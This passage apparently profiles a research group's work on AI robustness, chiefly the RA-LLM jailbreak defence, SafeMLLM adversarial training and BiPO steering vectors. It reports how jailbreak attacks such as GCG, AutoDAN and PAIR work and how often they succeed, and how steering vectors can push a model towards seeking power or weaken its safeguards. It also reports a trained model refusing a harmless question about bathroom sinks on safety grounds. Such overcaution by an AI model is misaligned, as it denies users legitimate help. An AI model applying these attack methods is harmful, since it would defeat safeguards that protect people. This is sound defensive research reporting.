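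To test Glaze, the team trained Stable Diffusion on 24 works by an artist and used a classifier to check whether the new pictures had the artist's style. The classifier detected the style in 90.8% of the pictures after training on clean works, 42.5% after training on protected works, and 87.0% after training on protected works cleaned with IMPRESS. Adding a matching term to Glaze's objective barely helped, as IMPRESS still restored the figure to 81.9%. PhotoGuard was even weaker, and ordinary JPEG compression removed its protection about as well as IMPRESS did. Cao and colleagues had reproduced an April 2023 version of Glaze, so the figures don't cover later versions.

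In September 2023, a month before IMPRESS appeared, the group posted RA-LLM, a defence against jailbreaks. It seems to have been their first work on safety alignment.

### Counting the papers

Chen's online publication list had 70 entries in May 2026, 63 of them from 2020 or later. The table sorts those 63 by the words in their titles, with each paper in the first column that fits. The "language models" column is for titles containing "language model" or "LLM". The "attacks and defences" column is for titles containing "attack", "adversarial", "backdoor", "robust" or "perturbation", including longer forms such as "robustness". The "optimization" column is for titles containing "federated", "gradient" or "optimization".

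| Year | Language models | Attacks and defences | Optimization | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2021 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2023 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2024 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| 2025 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2026, to May | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The change took about three years. If anything, the table makes it look more sudden than it was, because LeapAttack and PromptFix are counted as attacks and defences although both deal with language. Conference dates also lag behind the work, as with RA-LLM, which is counted under 2024. Many of the papers in the first column are also about attacks, so the group is still working on its old question and has mostly changed the kind of model it studies.

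### Optimization continued

Optimization remained a separate line of work. Chen's early Penn State papers applied adaptive methods, the family that includes Padam, to federated learning. Devices in a federated system have to exchange updates constantly, and several of these papers deal with the communication overhead or with devices that hold very different data. The group published the most in this area in 2024, when it was also publishing on jailbreaks.

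The optimization work has recently moved to large models too. AltLoRA (2025) improves on low-rank adaptation, an efficient way to give a trained model further training. Low-rank adaptation freezes a large table of parameters, trains two thin tables and adds their product to it. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, that can mean training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. AltLoRA alternates between the two thin tables to follow the gradient of the full table more closely. ParaBlock (2026) trains language models across devices, updating one block of parameters at a time and overlapping communication with computation. Chen's first paper with Gu, ten years earlier, had also used block-by-block updates. Both recent methods serve the 2021 aim of training large models more efficiently, though neither title mentions robustness.

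### Students and colleagues

Two doctoral students, Bochuan Cao and Yuanpu Cao, have done much of the work on language models. Each has 14 papers with Chen on the list, including six that they share, and at least one of the two students is an author of 14 of the 17 papers in the table's first column. Bochuan Cao came to Penn State in August 2022 with a bachelor's degree from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and was the lead author of IMPRESS. Bochuan Cao interned at Bosch in 2024 and at ByteDance in 2025, then began looking for research and faculty jobs for 2026.

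Lu Lin, Chen's most frequent co-author with 16 papers, is an assistant professor in the same college and has a doctorate from the University of Virginia, where Chen also studied. Their joint work covers graphs, federated learning and language models. Ting Wang has 15 papers with Chen and Fenglong Ma has 14. Both were at Penn State when they worked on LeapAttack, and Wang had moved to Stony Brook University by October 2023.

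Yujia Wang, another student in the group, has written 10 papers with Chen. Nine are about optimization or federated learning, and Wang is first author of seven of those. In May 2026, Chen did not list Wang or either Cao among the group's alumni.

The alumni include seven research interns, all of whom published with Chen. Shuwen Chai, who developed AWM with Chen as a remote intern, is now a doctoral student at Northwestern University. Weiyu Sun and Tiejin Chen are doing doctorates at Georgia Tech and Arizona State University. The other four work at Amazon, Google, Ant Financial and Observe. Tianrong Zhang, the lead author of PromptFix, was a doctoral student in the group from 2022 to 2024.

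## Making safety training in language models harder to break

Chen's group has published both attacks on safety alignment and defences of it. In its studies of attacks, the group reported that people could bypass the safety alignment of open-weight models or covertly undo it. Its first defence, RA-LLM, leaves the model unchanged and checks each prompt before the user gets an answer.

### Deleting parts of a prompt

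Deleting a few words can stop many jailbreaks from working, while the harmful request inside them remains recognizable. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM, a defense that uses this fragility to test for jailbreaks. The US Department of Homeland Security partly funded the work, which the team presented at the ACL conference in 2024.

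The model first receives the full prompt. If it refuses, the matter ends there. If it starts to answer, RA-LLM makes 20 copies of the prompt, deletes a random 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and gives the copies to the model. It reads only the first ten tokens of each reply, because refusals tend to open with phrases such as "I'm sorry". RA-LLM rejects the original prompt if

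(1/n) Σ sᵢ > t

Here n is the number of copies, sᵢ is 1 if the model refuses copy i and 0 if it doesn't, and t is a threshold. With n = 20 and t = 0.2, RA-LLM rejects a prompt when the model refuses more than four copies. Otherwise the user gets the answer to the full prompt.

For illustration, suppose the model has a 50% chance of refusing each shortened copy of a jailbreak, independently of the others. RA-LLM then rejects the jailbreak 99.4% of the time. If the chance of refusing each copy is 5% for a harmless question, RA-LLM rejects the question only 0.3% of the time. The test is less decisive between these values, and at 20% it rejects 37% of prompts.

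The threshold can't be zero because deleting words also damages harmless questions. In Cao and colleagues' example, "Do you like apples?" might become "Do you apples?", and the model might reply that it can't answer. If a single refusal were enough to reject a question, the harmless question in the illustration would be rejected 64% of the time.

### A guarantee with narrow conditions

The team also proved that RA-LLM rejects certain jailbreaks if it tests enough copies. Suppose a harmful request has N tokens and an attacker inserts a block of M tokens somewhere in it. The theorem has two conditions:

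N ≥ M(1 − p)/p

P(refusal) > t + c, wherever the block is

The share of tokens deleted is p. P(refusal) is the probability that the model refuses a shortened copy of the request when meaningless padding replaces the attacker's block. The probability that at least one of the attacker's tokens survives the deletion is c. If none survives, the copy is just a shortened version of the plain request. The attacker can therefore lower the refusal rate by at most c.

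These conditions are very hard to meet. At p = 0.3, the chance of deleting both tokens of a two-token block is below 0.09, so c is above 0.91 and t + c is above 1. No probability can exceed 1, so at the default settings the theorem covers only a single added token. Real jailbreaks are much longer, and the evidence that RA-LLM works against them comes only from experiments.

### Results and cost

Cao and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a meaningful answer without a typical refusal. GCG is an automated attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to a request. AutoDAN, also automated, evolves readable jailbreaks from a handwritten one.

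| Attack | Model | Success without RA-LLM | Success with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 98.7% | 10.7% |
| GCG | Guanaco | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Popular handwritten jailbreaks | Vicuna | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| Popular handwritten jailbreaks | Guanaco | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| Popular handwritten jailbreaks | GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 8.0% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 90.7% | 42.0% |
| AutoDAN | Guanaco | 98.7% | 16.7% |

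The team summarizes the result as a drop in attack success from nearly 100% to about 10% or less. That is roughly right for GCG and the handwritten jailbreaks, but AutoDAN still succeeded against Vicuna in 42% of cases.

The team used 150 real questions from Bing users to test how often RA-LLM rejects harmless prompts. With RA-LLM, the share of questions Guanaco answered fell from 95.3% to 92.0%, a difference of five questions. Vicuna answered one fewer question, and GPT-3.5 answered the same number as before.

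RA-LLM added 3.9 seconds to Vicuna's usual 21 seconds per prompt when the team tested it on attacks, where it can stop early, after enough refusals. A harmless prompt needs nearly all 20 copies, and a full run added 9.3 seconds, or 44%. The team estimated that, at GPT-4's prices at the time, the check cost 1.25 times as much as the answer itself, which would more than double the bill for someone who pays by the token.

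### Tests against better attackers

Chen's RayS work had shown that a defence can look strong until someone tries a better-suited attack. The RA-LLM team tried three such attacks on its own method. Repeating the added text to make it longer didn't help, though it also weakened the attack on the undefended model. AutoDAN and another automated attack found no working jailbreak when the team ran them directly against RA-LLM. A gradient-based search that tried to account for the random deletions made no progress.

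It's hard to know how much these failures prove. The team attributes the second to RA-LLM always returning the same refusal, which gives an automated attack no useful feedback. The toy classifier that rounded its total gave attackers no useful feedback either, and it was still easy to fool.

In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) independently tested RA-LLM, using its default settings, to compare it with their own detector. They used only jailbreaks that had already worked on the undefended model. PAIR, one of the attacks they added, uses a second language model to rewrite a request until it succeeds. The two right-hand columns show the share of harmless prompts that RA-LLM rejected in two standard collections.

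| Model | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | PAIR caught | AlpacaEval rejected | QNLI rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99.3% | 100% | not tested | 23.8% | 54.9% |
| Vicuna | 98.7% | 64.8% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.0% | 86.0% | not tested | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 16.0% | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | not tested | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0% |

These results are much less favourable. RA-LLM caught nearly all the GCG attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, but it also rejected many harmless prompts. On GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini it rejected almost nothing, harmful or harmless. Since RA-LLM judges a prompt only by how often the model refuses shortened copies of it, those models must have still answered most of the copies. The GPT-4 figures come from only 40 jailbreaks, but the GPT-4o-mini figures come from 500.

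The jailbreaks in this comparison targeted undefended models, so the comparison doesn't establish how well RA-LLM would resist an attacker who knows how it works. The evidence on that comes from the team that built RA-LLM.

### A return to adversarial training

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave RA-LLM out, so a defence has to change the model's parameters, as adversarial training does. Yin, Cao and colleagues, including Chen and Fenglong Ma, applied adversarial training to multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025). The CVPR computer vision conference accepted the paper for 2026, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

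Language models that accept pictures can be attacked with adversarial examples, which Chen studied as a doctoral student, and ordinary safety training doesn't prepare a model for them. VLGuard, an earlier defence, trains a model on harmful requests paired with safe replies. It worked well against harmful questions written inside a picture. But when tested with an optimized picture, a VLGuard-trained version of LLaVA-7B gave harmful answers in 88% of tests, compared with 75% for the original model.

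The new method, SafeMLLM, alternates between an attack and a repair. The attack keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts two blocks of soft tokens, the same kind of numerical inputs that PromptFix used, which don't have to match real words. One block goes before a harmful question, in place of an attacker's picture, and the other goes after it, in place of added text. The attack searches for the blocks that most favour a compliant reply over a refusal.

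In the repair, it holds the blocks fixed and adjusts the parameters to minimize

−log p(r | attacked question) − λ · log σ[log p(r | attacked question) − log p(c | attacked question)] − log p(y | ordinary question)

Here r is a refusal, c is the opening of a compliant reply, and y is the correct answer to a harmless question about a picture. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight, set to 0.1. The first term makes the refusal likely, the second makes it more likely than compliance, and the third preserves the model's ordinary usefulness. This is the same min-max problem as in adversarial training, with soft tokens in place of changes to pixels.

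The soft tokens also save time. A picture takes 576 tokens in LLaVA-13B, while each block has eight. One round of training took 39 seconds on that model, compared with 264 seconds when the attack optimized a real picture, and the defence was equally strong. Training took about four hours in total on one graphics processor, with 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless examples.

Yin and colleagues tested six models against six attacks and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether the answers were harmful. The table gives average attack success across the models. CAT is an earlier form of adversarial training that uses only text.

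| Attack | What the attacker changes | No defence | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Picture | 64.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA | Picture | 35.8% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG | Text | 59.0% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 81.2% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | Picture and text | 35.0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Picture and text | 16.5% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

The first four are white-box attacks on the defended model, so this is a harder test than most of those for RA-LLM. The results are far better than adversarial training has achieved for image classifiers, but the tasks differ because a jailbreak has to produce a usable harmful answer, while any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier. All six attacks were existing methods, and a new one designed specifically to defeat SafeMLLM might do better.

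The main side effect is excessive refusal. When the team left out the third term, one model declined to say how many sinks there were in a bathroom, citing safety. Its average score for answers to harmless questions, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell as low as 1.97, compared with 7.34 with the term included. With the full method, total scores on MM-Vet, a general test of 217 questions, rose slightly for five models and fell from 29.8 to 29.1 for the sixth, InstructBLIP-7B. That model's score for reading text in pictures fell much further, from 22.6 to 13.5. Neither test focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where excessive refusal is most likely.

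Yin and colleagues call SafeMLLM the first use of adversarial training on multimodal models. Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025) proposed another such method in *E2AT* about a month later. SafeMLLM is designed to defend only against jailbreaks, not to stop the owner of an open-weight copy from training the refusals away.

### Steering vectors

Chen's group has also tried to change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns a prompt into an answer. A steering vector is a direction added to those activations to shift the model's behaviour.

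The usual way to find a steering vector is to give the model many multiple-choice questions twice, once with each answer filled in, and average the difference in activations. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found a weakness in this method. In one example, the question was whether to keep a hoard of buried gold secret. The team filled in the greedy answer and added a vector meant to encourage wealth-seeking, but the model went on to advise honesty. The activations at the filled-in answer evidently didn't represent what the model would write next.

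The team's alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), finds the vector by its effect on whole answers:

min over v of the average of −log σ( dβ [ log(π(r_T | q, dv) / π(r_T | q)) − log(π(r_O | q, dv) / π(r_O | q)) ] )

Each question q in the data has an answer r_T that shows the target behaviour and an answer r_O that shows the opposite. The symbol π is the model's probability of giving an answer, with or without the vector v added at one layer. The setting β controls how far the steered model may move from the original, and d is randomly +1 or −1 for each batch.

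Suppose that β and d are both 1, and that adding v doubles the probability of the target answer and halves that of the opposite answer. The expression in square brackets is then log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss is 0.22, compared with 0.69 without the vector. When d is −1, the computer subtracts v instead, and the loss falls if the opposite answer becomes more likely. Training therefore produces a single vector that works in both directions, and a user can set the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number. For Llama-2-7B, which the team used, training changes only the 4,096 numbers in the vector and none of the model's roughly seven billion.

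Cao and colleagues report that BiPO could shift a model's persona, for example towards or away from seeking power. It also worked for truthfulness, hallucination, jailbreaks and defences against them. Vectors trained on one model also affected others, and several could work together. The method can help or harm safety, because it can both strengthen and weaken a behaviour. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so whoever runs the model decides how to use it.

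### Corrections for each question

A fixed steering vector shifts a model's activations the same way for every question. This may be too crude to correct hallucinations, since a false belief about medicine and a misquoted law probably need different corrections. *TruthFlow* (2025), by Hanyu Wang, Bochuan Cao, Yuanpu Cao and Chen, fits a correction to each question. A small additional network learns how activations differ between false and truthful answers. It then uses a new question's activations to generate a correction vector, which TruthFlow adds to the activations while the model writes its answer.

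The team tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness scores for written answers rose by 7% on average compared with the unmodified models. However, a model can also become more truthful by making fewer definite claims. In one of the team's examples, Llama 3's answer was scored as informative but false before the correction and truthful but not informative after it.

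Two later papers from the group also concern what a model holds internally. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text. A paper with Bochuan Cao, Changjiang Li and Ting Wang, presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, proposes supplying these instructions as internal activations, called "system vectors", which leaves no text to repeat. An ACL 2026 paper with Yuanpu Cao, Ziyi Yin and Fenglong Ma examines whether someone can edit a language model's factual opinions. Its title includes the word "manipulated" in brackets, so the concern seems to be misuse as well as correction.

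### Chen's public views

Chen does not appear to have given interviews or talks about AI safety for a general audience, or to have made policy statements, so Chen's views on the subject are visible only in co-authored papers. The RA-LLM paper describes existing safety alignment as "far from robust" and the search for a practical defence as urgent, but Chen wrote it with three other people. The dissertation, which Chen wrote alone, predates the group's work on alignment. The RA-LLM and SafeMLLM papers propose technical remedies for the misuse of models, and neither argues for or against regulation or the release of open-weight models.
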